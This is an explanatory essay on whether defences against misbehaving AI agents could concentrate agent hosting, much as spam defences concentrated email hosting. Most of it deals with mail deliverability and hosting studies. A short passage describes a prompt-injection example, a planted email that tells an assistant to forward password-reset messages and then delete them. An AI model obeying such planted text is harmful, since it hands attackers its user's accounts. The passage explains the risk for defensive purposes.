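# Will security pressures move personal AI agents onto a few large hosts?

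## What it means to host a personal agent, and why security might concentrate hosting

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person across that person's accounts and the web. It reads mail, keeps a calendar, fills in forms, buys things and writes to other people, often while its user is doing something else. Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, and both agents run on their makers' servers. Some people run an agent themselves, using open-source software such as OpenClaw.

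The host of an agent is whoever runs the machine and software on which the agent operates. Who hosts an agent matters because the host can usually see what the agent does and can change it or switch it off. Email is a precedent for concentrated hosting, since anyone may run a mail server but few people do. Spam defences may be part of the reason, and defences against misbehaving agents could similarly affect where agents run.

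### The layers of an agent

Suppose Maria gets an email inviting her to a meeting in Lyon on Thursday morning. Her agent reads the email, sees in her calendar that she is free, picks a train on a railway company's website and pays for the ticket. This is an ordinary errand for a personal agent. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among the tasks OpenAI had in mind. The errand takes five layers to carry out, and a different party can supply each one.

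The model is the trained network that reads the invitation and infers that Maria needs a ticket. The software around it, which engineers often call the harness, runs the agent. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code and configuration other than the model. In Maria's case, the harness passes the email to the model, gives it tools such as a calendar search, and controls when it stops to ask her.

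The agent then needs a browser, which runs on a machine whose network address the railway's website can see. The agent also presents an identity, which might be Maria's own login, a cryptographic signature from the host, or just the browser's name. *AI Identity* (2026) separates several things that an agent's identity can refer to: the model, the agent built on it, the running copy (one configuration may run as thousands of copies at once), and the authority a person has delegated to any of these. A railway company that wants to know whom to bill cares mostly about the delegation, but to block a misbehaving program it needs to know which agent or copy is at fault.

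The last layer consists of the tools and accounts: the mailbox, the calendar, the railway account and the payment card. The table compares two ways of providing the five layers, based on Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and OpenClaw's documentation.

| Layer | Muse | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Muse Spark, Meta's own | Any of several companies' models, or one on the user's machine |
| Software | Meta's, on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud | OpenClaw, on the user's computer or a rented server |
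| Browser and network address | A browser on the same virtual machine | A browser on the user's machine, or one rented from a browser company |
| Identity | The user's logins, which Muse can use without seeing | The user's logins, which the user may have to enter by hand |
| Tools and accounts | Apps the user connects, with Stripe's Link for payment | Apps and chat services the user connects |

A hosted agent runs on a company's servers. With a self-hosted agent, the user runs the software, at home or on a rented server, even if that software calls a company's model. "Self-hosted" therefore usually describes only the software layer, not the other four. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, sessions, memory files and settings stay on the user's machine, while prompts go to model companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and chat platforms such as WhatsApp keep the messages that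 pass through them. The user hosts the "gateway", which *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes as the platform's central coordination point.

The browser can also run on another company's machines, since OpenClaw supports remote browsers from providers such as Browserless and Browserbase. Maria could run a self-hosted agent that reads a mailbox hosted by Google, uses a model hosted by Anthropic, opens the railway's website in a Browserbase browser and reports to her over WhatsApp. If she rents the server as well, none of the hardware is hers. She still controls the coordination: which model the agent calls, what it remembers, and when it must ask for her approval.

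She can also run the model herself if she has the equipment. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* explains how to connect OpenClaw to a model on the user's own graphics card. It uses a 27-billion-parameter open model as its example and recommends smaller models for smaller cards. Her prompts to the model then stay at home, but the agent still uses mailbox, railway and bank services that run on outside servers.

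Hosted agents do not fit a clean division either. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, but has access to local files and programs in the desktop app. The product also keeps its tools separate from its remote browser, which, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, is for tasks that a connected app cannot complete. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* adds that users sign in to websites on that remote machine, separately from the cookies and history of their own browser, so the work continues after their computer is off.

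The railway can see a network address, browser behaviour, a login and a card number. It generally cannot see who runs the harness, and it may not be able to tell which model chose the train. Any pressure that websites put on agents will apply first to the network address and the identity, and will affect the choice of host only if the host supplies them.

### Centralization means control

One decentralized layer does not make a whole agent decentralized. *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols* (Schulzrinne, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of Amazon rebuilding S3, its cloud storage service, as a distributed hash table, a design that spreads data over many machines with no central index. The service might survive failures better, but its customers would have no more say in how it works and no more competing offers to choose from.

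Muse is a close parallel. It gives each user a dedicated virtual machine that no other user's agent can reach. The design is about as distributed as a cloud service can be, although Meta runs all of the machines.

In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham calls an internet function centralized when one party, or a handful of them, has the exclusive power to watch how people use it, take it over, control it or charge for its use. This definition fits agents well. The document was published in 2023 in the series that carries the internet's technical standards, but it represents Nottingham's own view and not a consensus of engineers. A host can lose one of these powers and keep others. Meta, for example, plans a version of Muse in which only the user holds the encryption key to the machine, so that Meta cannot read what is on it. That would take away much of Meta's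 power to watch, but it would not by itself stop Meta from changing the price or closing the service.

Nottingham also warns that efforts to decentralize one part of a system often just move the centralization elsewhere, as would happen if a million OpenClaw gateways all called the same two or three models. Centralization in hosting depends on how many independent parties run agents' software and how easily users can switch between them. Schulzrinne asks advocates of decentralization to say whether they would be content with three providers instead of one, or only with a server in every household. A server in every household is a very demanding standard, and users could have a real choice of hosts even if hosting fell far short of it.

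### Prompt injection, abuse and reputation

Three terms carry most of the security argument.

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. *Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) repeats Willison's example of a friendly message that asks somebody's assistant to forward the password-reset emails to a new address and then delete them from the inbox. Maria's errand is exposed from its first step, since the invitation may come from anyone. Fowler, following Willison, sees the danger in combining untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that reads strangers' mail, sees a private calendar and can send a payment has all three. Fowler knows of one person who gives the agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection, and has it leave drafts in a text file. This setup is much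 safer, but the agent could not buy Maria's ticket.

Abuse by agents is conduct that harms the people or services an agent deals with, whether or not its user intended it. An agent that sends ten thousand unwanted sales emails is abusive, even if its user only asked it to "find some customers". OpenClaw's advice to people who use it for sales outreach is to avoid spam and approve each message before it goes out.

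A source's reputation is a receiver's estimate, based on past behaviour, of how likely traffic from that source is to be abusive. If a railway has seen a hundred stolen cards used from one block of network addresses this week, it will probably ask the next visitor from that block for more proof than usual, even if that visitor is honest.

Prompt injection hurts the agent's own user first, but an attacker who controls the agent can then use it to spam or defraud other people, which damages the reputation of every source the agent acts from.

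### The argument for concentration

The argument applies Nottingham's point about email to agents. Running one's own mail server has become considerably more onerous, partly because of the complex mechanisms that fight spam. This gives people a reason to use a specialist provider, which contributes to market concentration. Large providers also have power over small ones, because the operator of a small server has little recourse if a large provider decides to distrust it. Nottingham presents spam defences as only one cause of this concentration.

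For agents, the reasoning would go as follows.

1. Strangers' agents are risky to receivers. An unknown agent may belong to a fraudster, may have a careless owner or may be acting on injected text, and the receiver cannot easily tell which. Records of fraud, spam or overload per visit, for agents and for human visitors, would test this. If agents cause no more trouble than people do, the argument has nothing to start from.

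2. Receivers judge agents by their source. One request for a ticket looks much like another, so the receiver falls back on reputation. Blocking rules that single out address ranges or named companies would be evidence for this step. It would fail if receivers mostly judged the individual customer, by login, payment or conduct on the site. This is one place where agents may differ from email: sending a message costs almost nothing, while a visitor who buys a ticket has to pay for it.

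3. Large sources are easier to judge and to hold to account. Part of this is arithmetic. If Maria's home address has made 20 visits to the railway without incident, that record is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with an abuse rate as high as 14%. If a large host has sent a million visits and 1,000 were abusive, the railway knows the rate is very close to 0.1%. A large host is also a company that can sign a contract, answer complaints and expel a customer. But the 0.1% is an average over everyone who uses the host, and it reveals little about the next visitor. A large host may attract abusers because its good name gives them cover, and then its honest users suffer for it, a situation known as shared fate. Abuse rates by size of host would help to settle the matter, along with records of what hosts do when somebody complains.

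4. Receivers refuse small sources or make costly demands of them. The demands might be puzzles, registration or repeated logins. OpenClaw instructs its agent to report logins, two-factor checks and captchas to the user as manual work instead of guessing, so each one costs Maria some of the time the agent was meant to save. The existence of such hurdles proves little, however, because hosted agents meet them too: ChatGPT Work also pauses for the user to sign in, as MacStories describes. Good evidence would come from sending the same request from a home connection and from a large host, and comparing the results. Equal treatment would break the step.

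5. Users move to large hosts. The best support would be people who gave up a self-hosted agent and named blocked requests as the reason. But they have other ways out. They might put up with the nuisance, connect through an official interface where the service offers one, or rent only a browser and address with a good reputation and keep the software at home. If most of them did the last of these, the browser layer would concentrate and hosting might not.

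The fifth step looks the most doubtful, because it assumes the layers go together. In email, the service that stores a mailbox commonly also sends its mail and carries the sending reputation. An agent's software and its network address are easier to separate, at least for now.

Security could also concentrate hosting even if receivers refuse no one. Users who fear prompt injection may choose a large host because they expect better protection there. Meta sells Muse partly on security. A second agent, called the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. A small host with equally good defences could also attract these users if they had some way of knowing the defences were good.

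### Other reasons to expect large hosts

Agents could end up on a few large hosts for reasons that have little to do with security, most obviously convenience. Schulzrinne argues that most people and firms have neither the skills nor the interest to install and run network services, and that any model that assumes they will is likely to remain niche. Muse needs no technical experience and works inside WhatsApp, while a self-hosted agent needs a machine that stays on and somebody to look after it. Most people who choose Muse will presumably never have had a website block an agent they ran themselves, so their choice is not evidence for the five steps.

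Price may also favor large hosts. Meta offers Muse free for most of what people need, and large operations have lower costs per user. The comparison is less clear for someone who would otherwise pay for a subscription. OpenClaw is free, and according to its *Hosted models*, users can sign in with supported subscriptions they already have or run a model locally, so a light user might spend very little.

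Better models would not necessarily concentrate hosting. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, describes Dots as agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. But if outside software can call an equally good model, model quality concentrates the supply of models but not hosting. It would start to concentrate hosting if companies kept their best models for their own agents or charged outsiders much more for them.

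Companies also bundle agents with products people already have. OpenAI made Dots part of the ChatGPT Plus subscription worldwide and switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2, 2026). A user who already pays for the subscription needs a reason to go elsewhere.

All of these causes predict large hosts, so a high market share for Meta or OpenAI cannot show which of them is responsible. Timing would help a little, because if users gather on large hosts before websites begin to treat small sources worse, the refusals did not bring them there. Differences between tasks would help more. Of the five everyday uses OpenClaw lists for its software, briefings, reminders and passing tasks between devices stay mostly within the user's own accounts, while research and browser automation depend on whether outside websites allow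 the agent access. If refusals are what moves people, self-hosting should decline for research and browser automation but hold steady for the other three uses, whereas convenience and price would reduce it for all five.

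## How spam defences treat a small mail server

Anyone with a computer, an internet connection and a domain name can run a mail server with free software. Getting other servers to accept its mail is harder. Deliverability is the chance that a legitimate email reaches the inbox instead of bouncing or landing in the spam folder. SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from 1982 and originally had no way to check who sent a message. Engineers have been adding checks since. According to APNIC's *Not that simple* (2023), the number of email standards more than quadrupled in two decades.

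Suppose Maria sets up a mail server on a computer at home, under her own domain, maria.example, and writes to a friend who uses Gmail. Google does not publish exactly how Gmail weighs its spam checks, but the main ones are well known.

### One message from a home server to Gmail

Maria's internet provider may stop the message before it reaches Gmail. Mail servers send each other mail through port 25, a numbered channel of an internet connection, and many providers block outgoing traffic on that port to stop infected home computers from sending spam. A commenter on a Hackaday article (2022) said this kept them from running a mail server. Another replied that an open port would not help, because nearly all mail servers had refused mail from home connections for over ten years.

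Receivers can do this because published lists show which address ranges belong to home customers. According to a contributor to *email self-hosting* (2025), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, receivers often assume that mail from these ranges comes from malware, and mark it down or refuse it. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* says Outlook.com may not accept connections from dynamic addresses, which change over time and are the kind most homes have. Maria can avoid both problems by renting a small server from a hosting company and sending mail from the server's address. A contributor to the same discussion, storner (2025), pays 9 euros a month for such a server.

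Gmail then checks the reverse DNS of the rented address. DNS, the internet's directory, turns a name into a numeric address, and a reverse record turns the address back into a name. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require Maria's address to lead to a name, such as mail.maria.example, and that name to lead back to the same address. Otherwise Gmail slows her mail down or refuses it. Maria can set the reverse record only if the company that controls the address lets her. Hosting companies usually do, but home internet providers often do not. Yahoo's *FAQs* add that a server without a reverse record can look like a home connection.

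Receiving servers also check blocklists, which record addresses that have sent spam. Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist who has run a mail server with a friend since the late 1990s, explains the lookup in *Self-hosting email the hard way from your own routable IPv4 block up*. The receiving server reverses the order of the numbers in the sender's address, adds the name of the list and looks up the result in DNS. For the address 192.0.2.5 and a list kept by Spamhaus, a large blocklist organisation, it looks up 5.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org. If a record exists, the address is on the list. Madhavapeddy's own server gives a sender three points for being on the Spamhaus list and two points for being on each of two smaller lists. It refuses the sender if Spamhaus lists the address or if both smaller lists do.

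A blocklist can hurt a sender who has done nothing wrong. One Hackaday reader inherited an address from a spammer and had to ask several lists to remove it. *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (2021) argues that blocklists invite extortion, because one party keeps the list while server operators choose to use it, and the operators do not have to justify that choice even to their own users.

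Gmail also has to establish whether the message really comes from maria.example. It uses three standards for this:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a DNS record in which Maria lists the addresses that may send mail for her domain. Gmail compares the connecting address with the list.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a cryptographic signature. Maria's server signs each message with a private key, and Gmail verifies the signature with a public key that she has put in DNS.
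- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the "From" line that her friend sees. Without it, a spammer could pass SPF and DKIM for evil.example and still write Maria's address in the "From" line. DMARC requires the domains to match. It also lets Maria tell receivers what to do with mail that fails, and ask them for reports.

The three give Gmail a reliable name to which it can attach a reputation, but they don't show that Maria is honest. A spammer can buy a domain and set up all three correctly. A signature on an agent's web request would have the same limit.

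Google tracks sending volume and feedback for each address and each domain. Yahoo also considers the links in a message and the reputation of the whole network the address belongs to. Maria's domain is new and has no record, which can be enough to put her mail in the spam folder. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, found that some services, including Gmail and Outlook, treated mail from new domains as spam until recipients had interacted with it enough, even when the messages were legitimate and passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The researchers had to mark their own test messages as "not spam" before the experiment could begin. Maria's friend could mark her message as "not spam" too, or add her to a contact list, which according to Google makes the spam folder less likely, but the friend would first have to know that there is a message to look for.

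Finally, a content filter checks the message's text. Madhavapeddy's server uses a Bayesian classifier, which learns from sorted mail how often words appear in spam and in wanted messages, then uses those frequencies to score each new message. A note about dinner should pass this filter easily.

*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam sent through residential proxies, which relay other people's traffic through home connections. Receiving servers rejected 76% of the deliveries. About 69% of the rejections were due to content, 30% to blocklists and only 0.3% to failed authentication. Since all of this mail was spam, the figures don't show how likely servers are to reject Maria's mail. But servers accepted 24% of the spam, in some cases only into a spam folder, so the refusal of mail from home addresses is less universal than the Hackaday reader believed.

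The table sets out what each check costs Maria.

| Check | Cost once | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Port 25 and home address ranges | Setting up a rented server | The rent |
| Reverse DNS | One setting or request | None until the address changes |
| Blocklists | Looking into the address's past and asking for removals | Watching the lists and appealing any new listing |
| SPF | One DNS record | An update whenever the sending address changes |
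| DKIM | A key, a DNS record and signing software | An occasional change of key |
| DMARC | One DNS record | Reading reports and fixing mail that fails after forwarding |
| Reputation | Weeks or months of sending little, with help from recipients | Regular sending, and appeals when a receiver blocks her |
| Content filter | None | Very little for personal mail |

Forwarding can make legitimate mail fail authentication checks. One of Madhavapeddy's reports from Yahoo showed messages failing both SPF and DKIM. Madhavapeddy had probably written to a mailing list at INRIA, a French research institute, whose server passed the messages on to a Yahoo user. They failed SPF because they arrived from INRIA's address, and they failed DKIM probably because INRIA's server had altered the headers that the signature covered.

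Most of the technical work can be finished. *Four modern mail systems for self-hosting*, published by the Dutch domain registry SIDN, reports that many hobbyists and small firms feel more or less obliged to use a big provider because older mail programs take so much work to configure. It also describes newer programs, such as Mox and Stalwart, that support all the security standards from the start. Software cannot supply a reputation in the same way, because a server's reputation depends on what receivers have seen from it and how they choose to judge that.

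### The rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo began enforcing new sender rules in February 2024, and Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025. All three companies' written rules require more of large senders than of small ones.

A domain becomes a bulk sender under Google's rules when it sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that subdomains count together and that a domain that reaches the threshold once keeps the status permanently. Bulk senders need SPF, DKIM and DMARC, a matching "From" line, and a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing mail. Other senders need SPF or DKIM, matching forward and reverse DNS, an encrypted connection and properly formatted messages. In November 2025 Google stepped up enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections for mail that breaks the rules.

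Yahoo refuses to name a number and defines a bulk sender only as one that sends a "significant volume". Microsoft's threshold is more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer accounts. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) lists these as accounts at outlook.com, hotmail.com and live.com. Domains above the threshold must pass SPF and DKIM and have a DMARC record, or their mail goes to the junk folder and may later bounce. Microsoft requires reverse DNS from all senders and strongly recommends SPF, DKIM and DMARC to those below the threshold. Small senders may not stay exempt, because the announcement, reposted as *Outlook.com New Requirements for High-Volume Senders*, says that enforcement "first targets large senders".

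Google tells all senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%, and preferably below 0.1%. Yahoo's limit is also 0.3%, but guides to its rules differ on who must meet it. Egressif's guide applies the limit to all senders, while Palisade's applies it only to bulk senders. Microsoft's policy page gives no figure.

These percentages make little sense for a household. Google calculates the rate daily, so one complaint on a day when Maria sends three messages would give her a rate of 33%. She probably could not see that rate. A Hackaday reader reports that the monitoring tools from Google and Microsoft are of no use to someone who sends 10 or even 100 messages a day.

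Small senders also get less help. Google offers what it calls mitigation for delivery problems, but only to bulk senders that meet all its requirements. Juvonen, who ran a personal server for two years, complains that tools, guidelines and remedies exist only for large-volume senders. That fairly describes Google's mitigation policy, but Yahoo invites new senders to submit a support request and may adjust their reputation after a review, and Microsoft has a support channel for anyone who follows its policies.

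None of the three companies' rule pages gives a measured effect, so it is unclear how much spam the rules have prevented. Few deliveries in the proxy study failed because of authentication, which is some reason to doubt that authentication alone stops much spam. But some of the spam that servers rejected for other reasons might also have failed authentication, and the rules may do more against forged senders than against spam in general.

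### Why reputation needs volume

The arithmetic that applied to Maria's visits to the railway's website also applies to her mail. The arithmetic is an illustration and does not describe how any filter actually works.

Suppose each of Maria's messages has the same chance *p* of drawing a complaint, independently of the others. The chance that *n* messages in a row draw none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A receiver can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 messages without a complaint, her true rate could still be as high as 3%. She needs about 1,000 messages without a complaint to show that it is below 0.3%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below Google's preferred 0.1%.

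If her household sends 20 messages a week, all to the same receiver, it takes 50 weeks to send the first 1,000 and almost three years to send 3,000. If only half the messages go to Gmail, reaching those totals there takes twice as long. A host that sends a million messages a day reaches 1,000 in under a minute and a half.

A single complaint in *n* messages raises the upper bound on the household's complaint rate to about 4.7/*n*, so Maria would need nearly 1,600 messages, or about 79 weeks, to show a rate below 0.3%. A receiver may also ignore older messages. If it considered only the last 30 days, it would have about 86 messages from her, and the bound could never fall below 3.5%, even with no complaints.

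In Coinerella's *Don't host email yourself* (2026), a startup founder describes sending login codes and notifications through a professional email service, from an address that no other customer used. One of Germany's largest email providers rejected the messages because the address had not sent it enough mail recently. After about a day of correspondence, the provider agreed to reset the address's reputation and said the change could take another day. Low volume can therefore be a problem even for senders who use a specialist company instead of running their own mail server.

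A filter can still accept Maria's first message if most small, correctly configured servers have proved harmless, or if her friend has written to her before. It will treat the message as riskier if most new senders turn out to be spammers. The arithmetic shows why small senders depend so much on these other signals, but not how often their mail fails.

### Neighbours and shared fate

Shared fate means that honest users suffer for an abuser's conduct. In email, it can extend to people whose only connection to the abuser is a similar IP address. A hosting company typically owns a range of consecutive addresses and rents them out one at a time. Cheap servers that anyone can rent within minutes suit spammers as well as Maria. If a few customers with addresses near hers send spam, a blocklist or a large email provider may block the whole range, including her server.

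Fenollosa, a programmer whose case became well known in 2022, objects to range blocking because he thinks nobody should be blocked for what a neighbour does. Defenders usually reply that a spammer who loses one address can quickly rent another, whereas blocking the whole range makes honest customers complain, which gives the hosting company a reason to expel spammers. Several Hackaday readers take this view and advise moving to a stricter company. One admits to "zealously" blocking rented servers, whole hosting companies and even countries. Some hosts do respond to the pressure. Madhavapeddy passes on a colleague's report that Hetzner, a German company, approves mail servers by hand to limit abuse.

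Customers of large providers share addresses too. According to Google's guidelines, any sender on a shared address affects the reputation of the others, and when the address reaches its sending quota, every domain that uses it has to stop sending. But a receiver that blocks a large provider loses mail its own users want, and those users will complain. If it blocks Maria's range, it loses very little wanted mail and gets few complaints.

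Madhavapeddy's server temporarily rejects mail from unfamiliar senders, which are supposed to try again. Apple's iCloud retries from a different address each time, so its mail could be delayed for hours. Madhavapeddy did not think the server was at fault, but he exempted Apple's entire range of nearly 17 million addresses from the test anyway. A large provider seems very unlikely to change its own settings to suit one household. Formally, though, the biggest receivers do not guarantee acceptance to large senders either. Google does not accept requests from email providers for such a guarantee, and Yahoo has no programme that offers one.

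Maria's mail should be less affected by her neighbours' behaviour if receivers judge domains more than IP addresses, since only she uses her domain. Yahoo now provides complaint reports by domain instead of by IP address. But the common blocklists still work by IP address, and a server that uses them to refuse a connection does so before it can check her domain's signature.

### People who gave up and people who did not

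*After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) is the best-known account of giving up a self-hosted mail server. Fenollosa started with a server at home in 1999, found that most receivers banned home IP addresses, and moved to a rented server. It had SPF, DKIM, DMARC and reverse DNS, and a testing service gave it 10 out of 10. For ten years Fenollosa had used its IP address only for personal mail and sent no spam. Messages still disappeared, some without a bounce, and in September 2022 Fenollosa moved the domain to a large provider.

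Fenollosa argues that large providers save computing power by discarding mail from suspect address ranges unread. This is plausible, since even Madhavapeddy's much smaller server refuses over 90% of incoming spam before reading any content, using checks that need little computing power. Fenollosa also suspects that providers want to stifle competition, as does wtarreau (2026), in *Forwarding services*. Neither has direct evidence of intent, and a provider that cared only about its own users' inboxes might behave much the same.

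To make the system fairer, Fenollosa proposes banning single addresses, for ten minutes at first and then for a day, a week and a month if the spam continues. Honest owners could then recover a tainted address. But according to the proxy study, spammers already spread their mail over many home connections to escape blocklists. Short bans on single addresses would make this easier. Fenollosa also suggests a paid appeal for legitimate servers, which seems easier to defend.

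Juvonen also gave up. Over two years, Juvonen sent mail from one domain and one address, and Gmail sometimes delivered it to the inbox and at other times marked it as spam, bounced it or dropped it without trace.

Other people have had far less trouble. One Hackaday reader had run a server for over 20 years and met a blocklist only once, which took a couple of days to fix. Another had had no trouble since 2015. A reply to Fenollosa published the same day, *Self-hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest* (2022), urges people to keep hosting their own email. Madhavapeddy's server also serves family and friends, and its mail to Gmail and Outlook seems to arrive reliably. But Madhavapeddy and two friends had first made the unusual effort of getting their own block of 256 addresses from Europe's address registry, so that no strangers would share it. That took between six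 months and a year, and the new setup had been running for only a few weeks when Madhavapeddy described it.

Garrett has run a mail server for over 20 years and now keeps it in the living room, where it receives mail directly (*Self hosting as much of my online presence as practical*, 2026). Garrett controls the stored mail but sends all outgoing mail through Google's relay service, expecting receivers to refuse mail from a home network address and to treat mail from a rented one little better. This is similar to keeping an agent's software at home and renting only its browser and network address.

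These accounts show that a careful sender can fail and that an independent server can work for decades, but not how common either outcome is. People who have just given up after a long effort to get their mail accepted by Gmail are more likely to write about it than people whose mail works, and an angry article then attracts replies from those who disagree. The writers also differ in their networks, recipients and habits. Someone who mostly answers other people's messages has an easier task than someone who writes to strangers. *Deliverability for the rest of us* (Scott, 2019) lists this difference among the first things for the owner of a small server to consider.

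Senders also have trouble checking whether their mail reaches the inbox. Coinerella's founder suggests that contented self-hosters may not have noticed how much of their mail goes to spam. This is speculation, but the Hackaday reader with the single blocklist problem learned of it only because a friend mentioned that no mail was arriving.

A controlled test would avoid most of these difficulties. It would send the same ordinary messages, all correctly authenticated, from a home connection, a cheap rented server, a long-established independent server and a large provider to accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and record where each message ended up. No such test appears to have been published. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) had people send mail to eleven differently configured domains, but it measured how well the senders supported newer standards, not whether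 mail reached an inbox. *Forward Pass* comes closer with its observation about new domains, but it studied forwarding and did not compare small servers with large ones.

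## How far email hosting has concentrated, and how much spam explains

Published estimates of the share of domains whose mail is handled by Google or Microsoft range from about 5% to over 60%, mostly because the studies counted different domains in different ways. The trend is clearer, since the studies that tracked domains over several years all found large hosts gaining share. Spam is a popular explanation for this growth, but several others fit the same figures.

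### Reading a mail provider from DNS

When Maria's friend replies to her, Gmail looks up the MX (mail exchanger) record for maria.example in DNS to find out which server accepts the domain's mail. If Maria runs her own server, the record might name mail.maria.example. If she pays for Google's business service, it will usually name a server such as aspmx.l.google.com. These records are public, so a researcher can look up millions of them and count how many point to each company.

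The server name in a domain's mail record can mislead about who handles its email. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of gsipartners.com, whose record names mailhost.gsipartners.com. That looks like the firm's own server, but the name leads to a Google address, and the server there identifies itself as mx.google.com. An IP address can mislead too. Mail for beats24-7.com goes to an address in Google's range, but the servers are run by an email security company that uses Google's cloud.

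To catch such cases, the team gave most weight to the security certificate a mail server presents, then to its greeting, and then to the name in the MX record. In a manual check of 1,200 domains, this method was right at least 97% of the time. Using the MX name alone was nearly as accurate on popular domains, but it was right only 40% of the time on random .com domains whose mail server had a unique name. Web hosting companies often name a customer's mail server after the customer, which makes a hosted domain look self-hosted.

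Filtering services hide which company hosts a mailbox. Mail for the University of California San Diego, for example, goes first to Proofpoint, which removes spam and malware and passes on the rest, so an outsider sees only Proofpoint. Spam Resource's *Who hosts mail for more domains* (2024) therefore leaves out any Google or Microsoft mailboxes behind such a filter.

An MX record doesn't prove that anyone uses the mailbox, either. Toorop points out in *Who is "really" running email?* that the French host OVH creates one automatically for every domain it registers, even if the owner only wants a website. Each domain also counts once, whatever its size, so a bakery with two mailboxes counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Gmail.com is a single domain despite its enormous number of personal accounts.

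MX records cover only incoming mail, which is the most serious limitation for the argument about spam. Garrett, who receives mail at home but sends it through Google's relay, would count as fully self-hosted.

### What the studies counted

In *Veiled in Clouds?*, Henze, Sanford and Hohlfeld (2017) looked up all 154 million .com, .net and .org domains in November 2016 and compared the results with a list of 31 large cloud services. About 52% of the domains used one of these services. GoDaddy, the world's largest seller of domain names, alone accounted for 35%, but the researchers did not know how many of its customers used the mail service that came with their domain.

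Liu and colleagues, at UC San Diego and the University of Twente, tracked 93,538 domains that stayed among the million most popular from 2017 to 2021. The share using Google for mail rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and the share using Microsoft from 7.9% to 10.8%, while self-hosting fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. They also tracked 580,537 random .com domains, where GoDaddy was the largest provider. Only 0.3% of these domains hosted their own mail, and most owners of small domains had never run a mail server.

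The study also found that about 5,300 popular domains that had been self-hosted no longer were by 2021. Some 1,500 of these moved to Google or Microsoft, more than moved to all the other leading providers together. Those that didn't move to a leading provider went to smaller ones or no longer had a mail server that answered. Since the number of self-hosted domains fell by only about 3,500, roughly 1,800 others must have become self-hosted, or seemed to because a scan had missed their servers.

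Seijsener (2025) examined the national domains of Estonia, France, Sweden, Switzerland and Slovakia in *From Diversity to Dominance*. This was a student project at the University of Amsterdam, supervised by the non-profit NLnet Labs. The records start in 2020 for Estonia, Sweden and Switzerland, and in 2022 for France and Slovakia. By 2025 the share of domains held by the five largest hosts ranged from 29.1% in Slovakia to 70.1% in Estonia, and it had grown in all five countries. The largest host in each country was a local or regional company.

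The longest data series on email hosting is in Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026), published by RIPE Labs, the research site of Europe's internet address registry. Berezin, who measures email infrastructure for a marketing company, classifies about 659,000 popular domains by mail host every day. In July 2026, Google received mail for 21.8% of them and Microsoft for 16.8%. The share with their own mail server had fallen from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%.

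Both self-hosting figures are probably too high. An earlier article from the same project, *The state of email infrastructure* (2026), put 24.1% of domains in a "generic" group, with server names such as mail.example.com, but cautioned that ordinary shared hosting also uses such names by default. The July article does not explain how it separates this group from domains that run their own server, and the two percentages are suspiciously close. The 2016 figure may also be inflated because Berezin recognises providers from a list of name patterns, and a list compiled in 2026 may well miss hosts that have since closed, making their old customers look self-hosted. The project also used a different ranking of popular domains before 2022. Liu's more careful measurement agrees with the direction of the trend, but the claim that self-hosting halved is much less certain.

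*State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) is the broadest of the recent counts, covering 30.3 million domains of every size. Google had 12.0% of them and Microsoft 9.6%, while 53% used providers outside the top 20, each of which had less than 0.3%.

Such numbers don't form a reliable single history, because they come from different measures. Ruohonen's *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) found about 24% of popular domains at Google or Microsoft. In a reply to Ruohonen, Berezin compares this with the 38.6% of 2026 and infers growth of roughly two points a year, while noting that the two measures differ. The problem becomes obvious when more of the published figures are compared. The table includes one from APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023), which covers the million most popular domains.

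| Study | Date of data | Domains | Google and Microsoft together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruohonen | November 2019 | Popular | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues | June 2021 | Popular throughout 2017–2021 | 39.3% |
| APNIC | 2023 | Popular | Over 60% |
| Seijsener | January 2025 | Five European countries | 5–18%, depending on the country |
| Rob | May 2026 | All sizes | 21.6% |
| Berezin | July 2026 | Popular | 38.6% |

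Only changes within one study, measured the same way throughout, are good evidence of growth. The four rows for popular domains come from studies that used different methods. Reading them as one series would imply that the two companies gained 36 points in under four years and then lost more than 20, which did not happen. Ruohonen and Berezin matched server names, while Liu also looked at the machines behind the names. APNIC's method counts a domain once for each provider address in its records, so a Google customer with servers at both google.com and googlemail.com can count twice.

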